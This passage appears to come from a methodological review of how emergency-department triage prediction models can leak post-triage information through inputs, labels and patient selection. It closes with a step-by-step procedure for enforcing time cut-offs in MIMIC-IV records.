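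In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Using only predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, they found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when they also excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version therefore seems to depend far less than the old one on clinicians having already acted.

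In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The study could therefore measure how early the model flagged patients whom clinicians later recognised, but not whether it would find patients they never suspected. Staff could also see the model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but found that sepsis rates did not change after the model was introduced.

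For triage, the most important limitation is that Epic advises against using the score in the first hour if no blood count is available. Because of this advice, the study left out 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The man with abdominal pain had no blood count until two hours after he arrived, so the model could not have given the triage nurse a reliable score.

A second evaluation hid the scores from staff to avoid the influence of alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 and did not fall when they kept only predictions made before the order for blood cultures or antibiotics. For predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC was 0.75.

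They conclude that performance before recognition did not deteriorate significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate figure. But the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, so the restriction probably also changed the mix of patients. It may have removed many patients who never had a lactate order and rarely had sepsis. As Yang and colleagues warn, a drop in performance after such a restriction does not directly measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement.

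### The nurse's level as an input

An outcome model that can use the nurse's ESI level without leakage may still add nothing to the nurse's judgement. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a critical outcome, and the nurses put 200 patients in levels 1 and 2, including 14 of the 20. A model that flags those 200 patients flags 70% of the critical patients and correctly leaves out 794 of the 980 others, or 81%. Its AUROC is 0.755, but it misses all 6 critical patients whom the nurses rated as less urgent.

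Testing the model separately within each triage level reveals this, because a model that only repeats the level has an AUROC of 0.5 there. Dutta and colleagues report that the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.88 among level 3 patients and 0.74 among level 1 patients, so it did more than repeat the triage level. However, it made predictions throughout the visit, using data that a triage model would not have.

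The triage level can also add information to the other inputs. A nurse may notice that a patient is grey and sweating, which is not recorded in any column. In the Israeli model described in *Development of a Triage-Level Predictive Model for Hospitalization in the Emergency Department*, a more urgent triage level multiplied the odds of admission by 1.45 after adjustment for the other inputs, while an oxygen saturation below 95% multiplied them by 3.32. The model came from only 879 patients, so both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the level added some information beyond the other inputs.

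*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested a model against triage nurses in six New York emergency departments. At the end of triage, nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. Across 46,912 visits, the model identified 70.8% of admissions and the nurses identified 64.8%. When the model predicted admission, it was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the nurses.

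The model's inputs included the nurse's triage note and the ESI level the nurse assigned, which was among the strongest single predictors. The result therefore compares a nurse's yes-or-no guess with a model that combines the nurse's assessment with the patient's history, and it doesn't show that a model could replace that assessment.

Nover and colleagues also tried adding the nurse's guess to the model. Accuracy was 86.2% with it and 86.7% without, and they concluded that the guess added no value. One explanation is that the triage level and the note already contained the nurse's opinion. Another is that their method was crude. It took a majority vote between the model and the nurse, so it predicted admission only when both did. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, since predicting that every patient would go home would have been right about 80% of the time.

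The alternative is to leave the triage level out of the model's inputs and use it for comparison, as in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*. The paper compares ESI with a model that uses vital signs, complaint and existing illnesses, so any advantage the model has over the nurses' levels can't come from the levels themselves.

### Tests ordered at triage

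Many departments let triage nurses order certain tests under a standing protocol. If the protocol requires an electrocardiogram for every adult with chest pain, the order adds no information beyond the complaint, but if nurses can choose, it also reflects what they suspect. The order looks the same in the record either way, so a developer needs to know which rule the department followed.

Some models use records of clinicians' judgement directly as predictors. *Predicting Hospital Ward Admission from the Emergency Department* lists a Dutch model that includes the triage category and whether staff drew blood. Its AUROC was 0.86 for patients under 70 and 0.77 for older ones. Admission may be harder to predict in older patients for many reasons. One could be that staff test most of them, so a blood test would distinguish less between those who are admitted and those who are not.

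A change of protocol can make a model's predictions wrong even when every order it uses was placed during triage. Suppose that nurses had placed the lactate orders in the earlier example during triage, so that the model legitimately learned to associate an order with a 31% risk of a critical outcome. If the hospital then starts measuring lactate in everyone, the model will predict about 308 critical outcomes in the next 1,000 patients, although there will still be 100.

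### Forecasting demand for beds

Care-process signals are useful to a bed planner, who does not know what the clinicians think. For example, a request for a specialist's opinion is good evidence that a patient will need a ward bed that evening. Admission is a clinician's decision, so it makes sense to predict it from signs of what clinicians are deciding.

In *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) built a system to predict admissions at a London teaching hospital. It used 12 models, each trained on patients at a different point in their visit, from arrival to 12 hours. The inputs included triage scores, time in the resuscitation area, the number of measurements, requests for laboratory tests and consultations with specialists. Triage scores mattered most in the first hour, and consultations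 mattered throughout, especially between three and six hours.

Four times a day, the system estimates each current patient's probability of admission and combines the estimates. For three patients with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected number of admissions is 1.6. The system also calculates the probability of each possible total, allows for how long admissions usually take, and adds patients who have not yet arrived.

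Over 97 test days, King and colleagues' system forecast admissions in the eight hours after 4 p.m. with an average error of 4.0 patients, compared with 6.5 for the hospital's usual method, a six-week rolling average. The rolling average ignores who is in the department, so it is easy to outperform, and King and colleagues did not report how the system performs without care-process signals. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the system's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 4.2 compared with 4.9 for the rolling average. Patients and hospital routines both changed in that period, and a system that relies on routines needs regular checks and retraining.

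### Finding patients the nurse missed

The same signals hinder a model meant to catch patients whom the nurse has rated too low, because the signals are missing or falsely reassuring for these patients. A model that takes the triage level as an input would tend to lower its risk estimate for these patients.

The same can happen with legitimate data. In Siddappa and colleagues' three-hour models, adding laboratory results improved performance overall but made it harder to identify admitted patients who had no results yet.

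Removing the triage level and the orders from a model's inputs does not remove all of the nurse's judgement, because that judgement can also affect which vital signs are recorded. A department could reduce this problem by measuring the same vital signs in every patient.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using the disagreement between a model of clinicians' actions and a model of the patient's physical state. At triage, the nurse's level could replace the first model. If a model trained on vital signs, age, complaint and history predicts a high risk for a patient in level 3, the nurse could reassess the patient. Such a model might have a lower overall AUROC than one that includes the level, but the more relevant measures would be how many critically ill patients it finds in levels 3 to 5 and how many unnecessary reassessments it causes for each one found.

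## Labels and patient groups defined by later events

A triage model must not use information recorded after triage as an input, but its label can be recorded later because developers need it only for training and testing. The record of the man with abdominal pain is a sound training example if the inputs are what staff knew at 14:16 and the label is the decision to admit him at 17:40. Later events cause problems when they affect the inputs as well as the label, or when they determine which patients enter the study.

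### Three ways to make an acuity label

The simplest acuity label is the level the nurse recorded. It needs no information from after triage, but it includes the nurses' errors, some of which have little to do with the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association writes in its handbook that nurses in crowded departments have tended to choose levels according to the beds available. The same patient might then get level 2 on a quiet morning and level 3 on a busy evening, and a model with arrival time as an input could learn this pattern.

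Another option is to have experts correct the nurses' levels. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, did this for KATE, using 147,052 triage records from two American hospitals. They trained a model on the nurses' levels, looked for records where it disagreed with the nurse, and gave 19,652 of these to an emergency nurse and two emergency physicians. The experts changed the level in 59% of them. Training on the corrected levels improved KATE's overall accuracy by 6.75%.

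Ivanov and colleagues drew 800 records at random for the test set and hid the nurse's triage level. Three clinicians rated each record from triage information alone and discussed any disagreements. KATE matched the clinicians' final level in 75.9% of cases, and the nurses matched it in 59.8%.

Because the clinicians saw nothing recorded after triage, a model can't score higher against this label by using later information. The label has other weaknesses. The experts never reviewed training records in which the model and the nurse made the same mistake. The clinicians also dropped 71 of the 800 test records because the notes were too thin or they could not agree, but a model in clinical use would have to rate such patients. On the remaining records, the three clinicians matched the agreed level only 75.3% of the time on average, although each had helped to set it. The clinicians judged a written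 record, while the nurse had seen the patient, so some of the nurses' "errors" may reflect things they noticed and didn't write down.

The third option is to rebuild the level from the care the patient went on to receive. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, wrote the rules behind their finding that nurses at hospitals in California mistriaged about one patient in three. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses sorted drugs, procedures and other events into four levels of intervention. A ventilator within an hour of arrival, for example, is a level 1 intervention, and the same treatment later is level 2. The rules then compare the nurse's level with these interventions and with the number of kinds of resource used:

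| Nurse's level | Too low if the patient had | Too high if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no level 1 or 2 intervention |
| 2 | A level 1 intervention | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | A level 1 or 2 intervention | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | Any intervention, more than one kind of resource, or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any intervention, any resource, or admission | – |

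By these rules, nurses overestimated the urgency of 28.9% of visits and underestimated it in 3.3%. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the algorithm's classifications agreed with them in 96% of cases.

The rules use later events to assess whether the nurse chose the right triage level. Sax and colleagues state that their comparison assumes staff knew the patient's exact needs at triage, and that it can't fully allow for unexpected deterioration. If the man with abdominal pain had needed a pressurized breathing mask at 17:00, the rules would have counted his level 3 as a mistake, although nothing at 14:16 suggested he would need one. The rules also differ from the ESI in places. A patient in severe pain can properly be level 2 under the ESI whatever resources they need, but if one injection solves the problem, the rules count that patient as overtriaged.

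A rebuilt level also depends on the physician. Sax and colleagues cite studies in which emergency physicians differed twofold in their use of resources. If a cautious physician orders an X-ray as well as a blood test, the patient's rebuilt level changes from 4 to 3.

At Hospital Moinhos de Vento in Porto Alegre, Brazil, a version of this label relies on the treating physician's judgement. For administrative reasons, the physician enters a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing which resources the patient used and what happened. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) grouped the levels into high, moderate and low urgency and found that nurse and physician differed in 16,426 of 96,071 visits (17%). Their figures imply that about 8% of patients were overtriaged, compared with 28.9% in California. The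 hospitals differ, and merging levels 4 and 5 hides some disagreements, but much of the gap may come from how the two studies defined the label.

| Label | Information behind it | What a model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's recorded level | What the nurse saw and heard at triage | What a nurse would decide |
| Level corrected by experts, as in KATE's test set | The written triage record | What experts would decide from the record |
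| Level rebuilt from care | The whole visit | How much care the patient will receive |

The rebuilt level is a legitimate label because levels 3 to 5 are forecasts of resource use. It makes sense to train a model on the resources patients actually used, provided the model predicts them from triage information alone.

### Labels that the inputs can recompute

A developer who reconstructs triage levels from the care patients received has the resource counts in the same table as the triage data. If those counts stay among the inputs, the model only has to learn the rule used to assign the levels.

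Suppose a developer labels 1,000 stable patients by how many kinds of resource they used: level 5 for none, level 4 for one, and level 3 for two or more. The inputs include the numbers of laboratory orders, scans, intravenous fluids and injections. A simple decision tree can reproduce all 1,000 labels by counting how many of these numbers are above zero, so it reaches 100% accuracy without learning anything about the patients.

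At triage, nobody has ordered anything yet, so every count is zero and the model assigns everyone level 5, the least urgent. This is correct for 150 patients (15%) but wrong for the rest, including the 600 who will need the most care.

A label computed from other columns can be written as y = g(R), where g is a fixed rule and R is the set of columns it uses. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, studied such labels in two public data sets for autism screening. In the data on toddlers, the label is "yes" exactly when a child scores above 3 on a ten-item questionnaire. Earlier researchers had used the answers or the score as inputs and reported accuracies above 95%. When Ben Ammar and Karamti removed both from the combined data on 7,129 people and kept only age, sex and a few other background details, the best AUROC was 0.766. More complex models did no better.

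A time cut-off would not have caught this error, because the parents' answers are available when the model runs. Such a model would keep its high score in live use, but adding up the ten answers would give the same result. The model predicts the result of the questionnaire and has not been shown to predict a diagnosis of autism.

Labels for whether triage was correct can be built partly from the same measurements a model uses as inputs. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of Pediatric Mental Health Conditions with ESI*, an article on an education site for emergency clinicians, describes a study of 78,411 visits by children with behavioural health concerns. The researchers judged whether each child's triage level was right using vital signs, level of consciousness, pain scores, emergency medicines, resources and the child's destination after the visit. Of the visits with complete data, they classed 57% as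 overtriaged, 34% as correct and 8.5% as undertriaged. A model trained to predict this label from the triage vital signs and pain score would use only information available at triage. But part of its accuracy would come from reproducing the rule that defined the label, and that part would be little evidence that the rule identifies the right children.

When a rule is used to rebuild the triage level, the model's inputs should exclude every column that the rule uses and that staff fill in after triage. They should also exclude closely related columns, such as the total charge for the visit or the number of medicines dispensed, because a model can estimate the resource count from them.

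### Levels that change after triage

The triage level in the record may have been assigned after triage. If the man with abdominal pain had still been in the waiting room at 16:30, with a heart rate of 118 and a blood pressure of 98/58, the nurse could have raised him from level 3 to level 2. Some record systems keep both levels with their times, while others overwrite the first.

The harm from overwriting depends on how the developer uses the level. If the level is the label for an acuity model, the row pairs a 2 based on the vital signs from 16:30 with the vital signs from 14:16. The model learns that a heart rate of 94 and normal blood pressure can mean level 2, which makes its predictions noisier. If the level is an input to an outcome model, using the 2 is label leakage.

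MIMIC's triage table has a single acuity value for each visit, so a researcher can't see whether a nurse changed it. The table's description of level 1 includes patients who immediately need a medicine or procedure, such as naloxone for an opioid overdose or an electric shock to correct the heart rhythm. For these patients, the level may partly record what staff were already doing.

Some departments also re-triage patients routinely. One nurse assigns a level after a two-minute conversation, and a second nurse confirms or changes it after a full assessment, which can be up to an hour later on a busy day. Either level could be "the triage level", so a developer has to choose the one that matches the prediction time.

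There is little evidence on how often triage levels change. *Factors related to changes in severity among adult and older adult patients* reports two ESI assessments for each of 421 patients at an internal medicine clinic. The second was more urgent for 27.1% of patients and less urgent for 11.2%. Emergency departments may differ a good deal from this clinic, where nearly two thirds of patients started at level 4.

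If the record distinguishes initial from repeat triage assessments, developers can keep only the initial ones. *Predicting Intensive Care Unit admission among patients presenting to the emergency department* used data from two hospitals, one of which triages some patients again to change their priority, start a treatment pathway or correct the record. The researchers excluded these repeat assessments because only some patients have them.

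### The landmark design

The landmark design, which Siddappa and colleagues used three hours after arrival, can also take the end of triage as its prediction time, or landmark. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this at a large hospital in Luzhou, China, in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*. Their landmark came a median of 8 minutes after arrival. The design has three requirements:

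1. Patients must be free of the outcome at the landmark.
2. Inputs must have entered the record by the landmark. The study used 16, among them age, complaint, vital signs, existing illnesses and the triage level.
3. Only events after the landmark count as outcomes, within a period that is the same for everyone, here 72 hours.

For the man with abdominal pain, the period would run from 14:16 on Tuesday to 14:16 on Friday.

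In the study by Wu and colleagues, the outcome was admission to intensive care, a breathing tube or ventilator, resuscitation, death in hospital, or an escalation of care. Escalation carries the greatest risk of leakage because a more urgent triage level can bring a patient more attention, and the level was among the inputs. The study therefore counted an escalation only if staff had given a treatment, such as a drug to raise the blood pressure or high-flow oxygen. A more urgent triage level, a move to the resuscitation area or an order that nobody carried out did not count. Two physicians checked the events without seeing the inputs or the predictions.

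All 1,842 patients were free of the outcome at the landmark, and 214 (11.6%) had a critical event in the next 72 hours. The earliest event came 16 minutes after triage, and 31 came within the first hour. In repeated cross-validation, which trains and tests a model on different parts of the data in turn, the two best models reached AUROCs of 0.833 and 0.831. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.821.

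The study also tested how far the result depended on the nurse's level and on the escalation outcome. It did this with 553 patients whom the researchers had set aside but had already examined in an earlier analysis, so they treat the figures as exploratory:

| Model and outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Triage level alone | 0.746 |
| Triage level and five vital signs | 0.805 |
| Full model | 0.828 |
| Full model, escalation not counted as an outcome | 0.812 |
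| Model without the triage level | 0.817 |
| Without the triage level or the escalation outcome | 0.801 |

The drops are small, so the model's predictions did not simply reproduce the nurse's judgement. With only 64 events among the 553 patients, differences of one or two hundredths are too uncertain to interpret further. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that intensive care admission is still a clinician's decision in every row.

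An AUROC of 0.83 without post-triage inputs is good evidence that triage information can rank these patients by risk. It is less clear whether this information can do the same for everyone who comes to triage, because of how the patients entered the study.

### Choosing patients by what happened next

An eligibility rule has to pass the same test as an input: staff must be able to apply it at the prediction time. The cohort in Luzhou passed through several rules that a triage nurse could not apply:

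| Step | Visits left | Could a nurse apply it at triage? |
|---|---|---|
| All emergency visits, 2022 to 2025 | 229,245 | – |
| Adults with a completed electronic triage record | 61,384 | Yes |
| Entered observation or hospital care | 2,518 | No |
| Records linked across the hospital's databases | 2,247 | No |
| First eligible visit, alive at triage, no missing triage data | 2,008 | Yes |
| Not transferred elsewhere, 72-hour outcome verified | 1,842 | No |

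Restricting the study to adults who entered observation or hospital care removed 96% of those triaged. A nurse who has just finished triage doesn't know which patients will be in the remaining 4%. By the time staff know, they usually have test results and a physician's assessment, and would want a model that uses them. Users would therefore rarely know that a patient belongs to the group the model learned from while having only the information it uses.

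Wu and colleagues say that their patients were probably sicker than the department's other patients, and that the results do not apply to people who go home after a short visit. Post-triage information entered the study through the choice of patients, not through the model's inputs.

The most direct effect is on the event rate. If critical events had been as common among all 2,518 patients who entered the pathway as among the 1,842 in the study, there would have been about 292. If no other adult had a critical event, the rate among all 61,384 would be 0.48%, about a twenty-fourth of the rate in the study. The true rate is probably higher, since some patients who went home without follow-up may have become critically ill. In the California hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, 1.3% of emergency patients went to intensive care, and Raita and colleagues found a critical outcome in 2.1%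 of American visits.

The event rate determines how many alerts are right. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 42 of the 64 critical patients in the group of 553, or 65.6%, and correctly left out 384 of the 489 others, or 78.5%. If both shares stayed the same, 10,000 patients would produce these alerts:

| Event rate | Critical patients | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
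|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6%, as in the study | 1,160 | 761 | 1,901 | 28.6% |
| 2.1%, as in Raita and colleagues' data | 210 | 138 | 2,105 | 6.1% |
| 0.48%, the estimate for all triaged adults | 48 | 31 | 2,140 | 1.4% |

In the study, one alert in 3.5 was right. In the last row, it is about one in 70.

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the two shares would change. Most of the missing patients were healthier, with normal vital signs, and the model would correctly give no alert for more of them. If it gave no alert for 95% of the patients without a critical event, about 6% of alerts would be right at the lowest event rate, which is still a fifth of the figure in the study. The AUROC could well be higher in the whole department than in the study, since patients with minor complaints are easy to rank below the critically ill. Selecting patients by later events can therefore make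 a model's AUROC look worse while making the share of its alerts that are right look better.

Calibration suffers in a way that is harder to repair. Suppose the following patients come to triage, and every critical patient ends up in observation or hospital care:

| Patients at triage | Arrive | Enter hospital care | Critical | Risk among all | Risk among those in hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
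| Very low oxygen saturation | 100 | 90 | 30 | 30% | 33% |
| Mild abdominal pain, normal vital signs | 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 0.4% | 10% |

A model trained only on patients kept in hospital estimates a risk of 33% for those with low oxygen and 10% for those with mild pain. The first estimate is nearly right because staff keep almost all patients with low oxygen. The second is 25 times too high because staff keep only the few patients with mild pain in whom they later find something wrong. Dividing every prediction by 25 would correct the second estimate but lower the first to about 1%.

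The model was well calibrated among the patients in the study. Its calibration slope was 0.93, with a wide margin of error. A slope of 1 means that predictions spread out as much as the real risks do. This result applies to patients who entered hospital care, so a hospital would have to check calibration again on everyone who comes to triage.

Other studies also select patients by events after triage. Mansella and colleagues included only admitted patients whose physicians had decided to measure lactate, and the language-model tests that rely on discharge summaries include only patients who have one. By contrast, *Predicting Intensive Care Unit admission among patients presenting to the emergency department* kept only patients at triage levels 1 to 3. This also changes the event rate, but a nurse knows the level by the end of triage and can tell which patients the model is for. The same study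 also excluded patients transferred to another hospital's emergency department within 24 hours, which a nurse could not know at triage.

Selection can also happen in shared training data. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Triage Instruction Corpus* (Shen and Guo, 2025) offers 9,629 triage cases for training language models. Shen and Guo removed post-triage information from the case descriptions to prevent leakage. But they also used automated rules to find cases in which the nurse's triage level conflicted with the resources the patient later used, apparently to exclude them. If so, the corpus lacks many of the patients who turned out sicker or healthier than the nurse expected, and a model evaluated on it is tested on easier cases than a nurse sees.

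The corpus also has equal numbers of cases at levels 1 to 4, each 23% of the total, whereas nurses in California put 0.6% of patients in level 1. Balanced data can help a model learn about rare levels, but they distort test results. Suppose a model recognises 80% of level 1 patients and wrongly puts 3% of the others in level 1. Of the patients it put in level 1, 89% would belong there in the balanced set, but only about 14% would in the Californian departments.

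A study can avoid most of these problems by including everyone who completes triage and counting patients who go home as free of the outcome unless later records show otherwise. This takes more work because patients may become critically ill at home or at another hospital after they leave. Where follow-up is incomplete, researchers can calculate results under different assumptions about the missing patients, as with the range of event rates above.

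## Enforcing a time cut-off in electronic health records

Once a study includes everyone who completes triage, the developer must work out what each patient's record contained when triage ended. This is seldom easy, because many entries in hospital databases show only when an event happened, such as when a nurse drew blood, and not when it was recorded.

### Five times for one laboratory test

A single blood test has at least five times. For the man with abdominal pain, they might be:

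| Time | Step | What becomes visible in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | The physician orders a blood count | The order |
| 15:20 | A nurse draws the blood | The time of the sample |
| 16:01 | The laboratory's analyser produces the result | Nothing yet |
| 16:08 | The system stores the result | A white cell count of 17,800 |
| 16:20 | The physician opens the result | Nothing new |

The availability time is 16:08. A model that runs at 16:10 can use the count even though the physician hasn't opened it yet, and a warning might be most useful at that point. But if the hospital feeds the model from a copy of the record that refreshes on the hour, the model doesn't receive the count until 17:00, and the developer should use 17:00 as the availability time.

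Research databases often keep only one or two of these times. In MIMIC's *labevents* table of laboratory results, "charttime" is usually when staff took the sample, and "storetime" is when care providers could have seen the result. The charttime is usually much earlier.

A filter on sample time can admit results that nobody has seen yet. This error can affect a triage model when blood is drawn before the triage cut-off. Some triage nurses take blood themselves under a standing protocol, so a sample might be timed at 14:12 and its result at 14:55. A patient may also have given blood at a clinic that morning and come to the emergency department before the result was back. Filtering on store time instead excludes the result in both cases.

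Some databases do not record when a result became available. According to MIMIC, the time of a laboratory result in the older MIMIC-III is when staff took the sample, and results come back within 4 to 12 hours. Developers using such data have to assume a delay. Assuming 12 hours would exclude almost every result from the current emergency visit, while assuming one hour would let the model use slower results before they were available.

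### A rule with two conditions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, describe software that converts hospital records into a list of events for each patient, with the event time and the availability time in separate columns. A model that predicts at time τ may use an entry e only if

t_event(e) ≤ τ and t_available(e) ≤ τ

In other words, the later of the two times must not be after the prediction.

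Their example is a patient from the public demonstration subset of MIMIC-IV who spent 75 hours in hospital. Staff took blood for a thyroid test 40.10 hours after admission, and the result became available at 48.07 hours. For a prediction at 44.08 hours, the software withholds the result because it was not yet available. A filter on the sample time alone would have given the model the result about four hours too early.

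The first condition is needed because staff sometimes enter things ahead of time, even though a result can't exist before its test. According to MIMIC's guide to the times in MIMIC-III, a nurse may assess a patient's consciousness at 03:50 and chart it as the 04:00 assessment. A record can also contain a scan booked for 18:00. The first condition stops a model from treating that scan as done. The booking is a separate entry with its own time.

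The rule can be too strict. A second patient in the demonstration subset had fluid washed from the lungs at 553.87 hours, but the result's availability time is 2,012.72 hours, about 61 days later and close to the end of the stay. Staff probably saw at least preliminary findings much earlier, and the stored time may be that of a final version. Leaving the result out of a prediction made at 1,283.29 hours avoids leakage, but the model may then lack information that staff had.

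A more serious weakness is that the rule applies to whole entries, but staff can change part of an entry later. For the first patient's prediction at 44.08 hours, the software admits a record of a stool softener dispensed at 12.32 hours. The status in that record is "Discontinued via patient discharge", which staff could not have entered until the patient left, about 31 hours after the prediction. A model that predicts death in hospital or length of stay could learn from this status. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not track revisions or when individual fields became available.

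### How often the second time is missing

When a source has no availability time, EHR2Trace uses the event time instead and marks the entry so that researchers can decide whether to keep it. This optimistically assumes that the information was available immediately. Yang and colleagues had to make this assumption for 11.3% of timed events in the full MIMIC-IV data, and for 51.0% and 99.8% in extracts from two other hospital systems. MIMIC-IV is therefore unusually well suited to enforcing a cut-off, and developers who order data from a hospital should ask for store times at the outset.

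In the demonstration subset, the availability time was later than the event time for 71% of timed events, so the two times are not interchangeable for most entries. The subset has only 100 patients, and its data come from the hospital and intensive-care tables, so this figure is not an estimate for emergency visits. It also counts a one-minute delay the same as a one-day delay.

Converting data to a standard format can discard the time when the data became available. Yang and colleagues examined two published conversions of the same subset, one to OMOP and one to MEDS, which are common formats for sharing health records. Neither had a separate field for availability time. A developer who starts from such a file can filter only by event time and may not realise that the original database also recorded availability time.

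### Times in the MIMIC emergency tables

None of the six tables in MIMIC-IV's emergency module has a store time:

| Table | Contents | Times | Use in a model that runs at the end of triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| edstays | The visit | Arrival and departure | Arrival time, sex, race and means of arrival only |
| triage | First vital signs, pain, complaint, ESI level | None | Everything, except the level if it is the label |
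| vitalsign | Repeated vital signs | Charting | None |
| medrecon | Medicines taken at home | Charting | Only lists charted by the end of triage |
| pyxis | Medicines from the dispensing cabinet | Charting | None |
| diagnosis | Billing codes | None | None from this visit |

In the stays table, the columns for departure time and for how the patient left are obviously unusable at triage. The number that links a visit to a hospital stay also reveals the admission label, though less obviously, because according to MIMIC it is empty if the patient was not admitted.

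The hospital-stay number can also cause leakage when developers use it to attach laboratory results, which are in the hospital part of MIMIC-IV. Patients who went home have no hospital-stay number, so their laboratory results drop out. The presence of a laboratory value then identifies a patient as admitted, even if the value comes from the first hour. Solaiman and colleagues linked laboratory results this way for their first-hour benchmark, and the size of the effect there depends on how many of the 10,000 patients went home. Developers can avoid the problem by matching on the patient's own number and the time of the visit.

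The MIMIC documentation suggests using the arrival time as the closest approximation to the time of triage. EHR2Trace can also use the arrival time this way, and it marks the affected entries. This works well for a model that runs at the end of triage, because the developer can include the whole triage table and exclude almost everything else from the current visit.

Placing triage measurements at the time of arrival works less well if the prediction time is a fixed number of minutes after arrival. On a busy evening, a patient may wait 50 minutes for triage, so a model that runs at 15 minutes would receive measurements that nobody had taken yet. When triage is quick, a fixed window can instead include care given after triage. In the Luzhou study with the landmark design, triage ended a median of 8 minutes after arrival, so a 15-minute window would include about 7 minutes of care after triage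 for a typical patient there.

Staff repeat vital signs every one to four hours, according to MIMIC's *The vitalsign table*. The table has 1,564,610 rows, or three to four per visit. Each row has a charting time, which the developer of a model with a three-hour cut-off can treat as the time the reading became available, if they accept that nurses may have entered some readings late.

Some recorded times are wrong. Johnson and colleagues removed observations dated more than a year outside the visit, and they attribute most of these dates to typing errors. A reading dated a month too early would remain in the data and pass any cut-off at triage. A developer should therefore also require the charting time to fall between arrival and departure.

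**Home medicines.** Patients were taking their home medicines before the visit, but the model can use the list only once staff have charted it. MIMIC's *The medrecon table* gives that time. Counting rows would overstate how many medicines a patient takes, because a medicine has a row for each drug class it belongs to. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Adderall, which has three rows.

MIMIC's *The pyxis table* describes the time recorded for a dispensed medicine as the closest approximation to when the patient received the medicine, whereas Johnson and colleagues describe it as the time of dispensing. The difference doesn't matter for a triage model, which should use neither, and is probably small for a model that predicts later in the visit. The table also omits medicines that did not come from the dispensing cabinet, such as the large volumes of fluid used in resuscitation, so a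 patient in shock can look untreated.

Coders determine diagnoses after the patient has left the emergency department, and MIMIC's *The diagnosis table* lists no time column. Ramadan and Liu point out that hospital codes have the same problem, since staff can revise them during the stay and finalise them only after discharge.

Codes from earlier visits can be useful, but the developer has to guess when they became available. If a patient returns three days after a visit that took nine days to code, a live model would not have the codes from that visit, but a table built from the finished database would include them. Using codes only from, say, 30 days after the visit they describe would usually prevent this, but would also exclude some information that staff had.

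### A procedure for building the inputs

1. **Fix the prediction time.** Define it as an event in the record, such as the nurse completing the triage form. If the database lacks that time, write down the substitute and the assumption behind it, and repeat the analysis with another reasonable choice.

2. **List every field with its provenance.** For each one, note the source table and column, who fills it in, when that information becomes visible, and whether anyone can change it later. Include the fields that the table join brings in unasked, such as identification numbers. Fields without a time need a specific reason for staying. EHR2Trace keeps an approved list of stable properties and withholds other untimed attributes.

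3. **Filter the entries.** Apply both conditions of the rule to the raw rows before any join or calculation, while each value still has its times.

4. **Handle edited and backdated entries.** Use the earliest saved version of a field if the database keeps versions. If it keeps only the final one, treat the time of the last edit as the availability time, or leave the field out. Drop status columns that staff update as the visit goes on.

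Some timestamps also need correcting before the filter can work. In MIMIC-III, nurses often charted observations in hourly blocks, so a pulse taken at 14:43 could appear as 14:00 and pass a cut-off at 14:16 unless the filter also used the store time. Columns that hold only a date show midnight, which is earlier than nearly every triage that day, so it is safer to move these entries to the end of the day.

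5. **Build summaries only from what remains.** Counts, minimum values, last values and missing-value indicators should come from the filtered rows. The choice of a reading can also depend on later events. Solaiman and colleagues kept the first complete set of vital signs in the first hour, which is not necessarily the first set. If the triage nurse skipped the temperature, the model gets a later set.

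6. **Fit imputation and scaling on the training data.** The average that replaces a missing pulse should come from the training visits alone. This is a safeguard against train-test contamination, and the time filter does not cover it. It is easy to miss one step. Solaiman and colleagues learned their scaling and missing-value replacements from the training data, but for some short text fields they fitted the method that compresses the text on all the data, including the test set. Those fields contributed little to their model, so the effect was probably small.

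7. **Check sample patients by hand.** Print everything in a patient's record in order of availability, draw a line at the prediction time, and recalculate each input from the entries above the line. Include patients with unusual timelines, such as those in level 1, those who waited a long time and those whose level changed. Then delete everything below the line from the raw tables and run the program again. Every input should come out the same.

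For the man's visit, the list from step 2 might begin like this:

| Field | Who fills it in, and when | Can it change later? | Decision for a triage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate at triage | Triage nurse, 14:14 | Yes, if the nurse corrects the form | Use the version from 14:16 |
| ESI level | Triage nurse, 14:16 | Yes, after a second assessment | Use the first level, and only to predict outcomes |
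| Active medical problems | Any clinician, at any visit | Yes, at any time | Use only problems entered before 14:16 |
| Home medicines | Ward nurse, 18:20 | Yes | Leave out |
| Hospital-stay number | Admissions clerk, 17:50 | No | Leave out |

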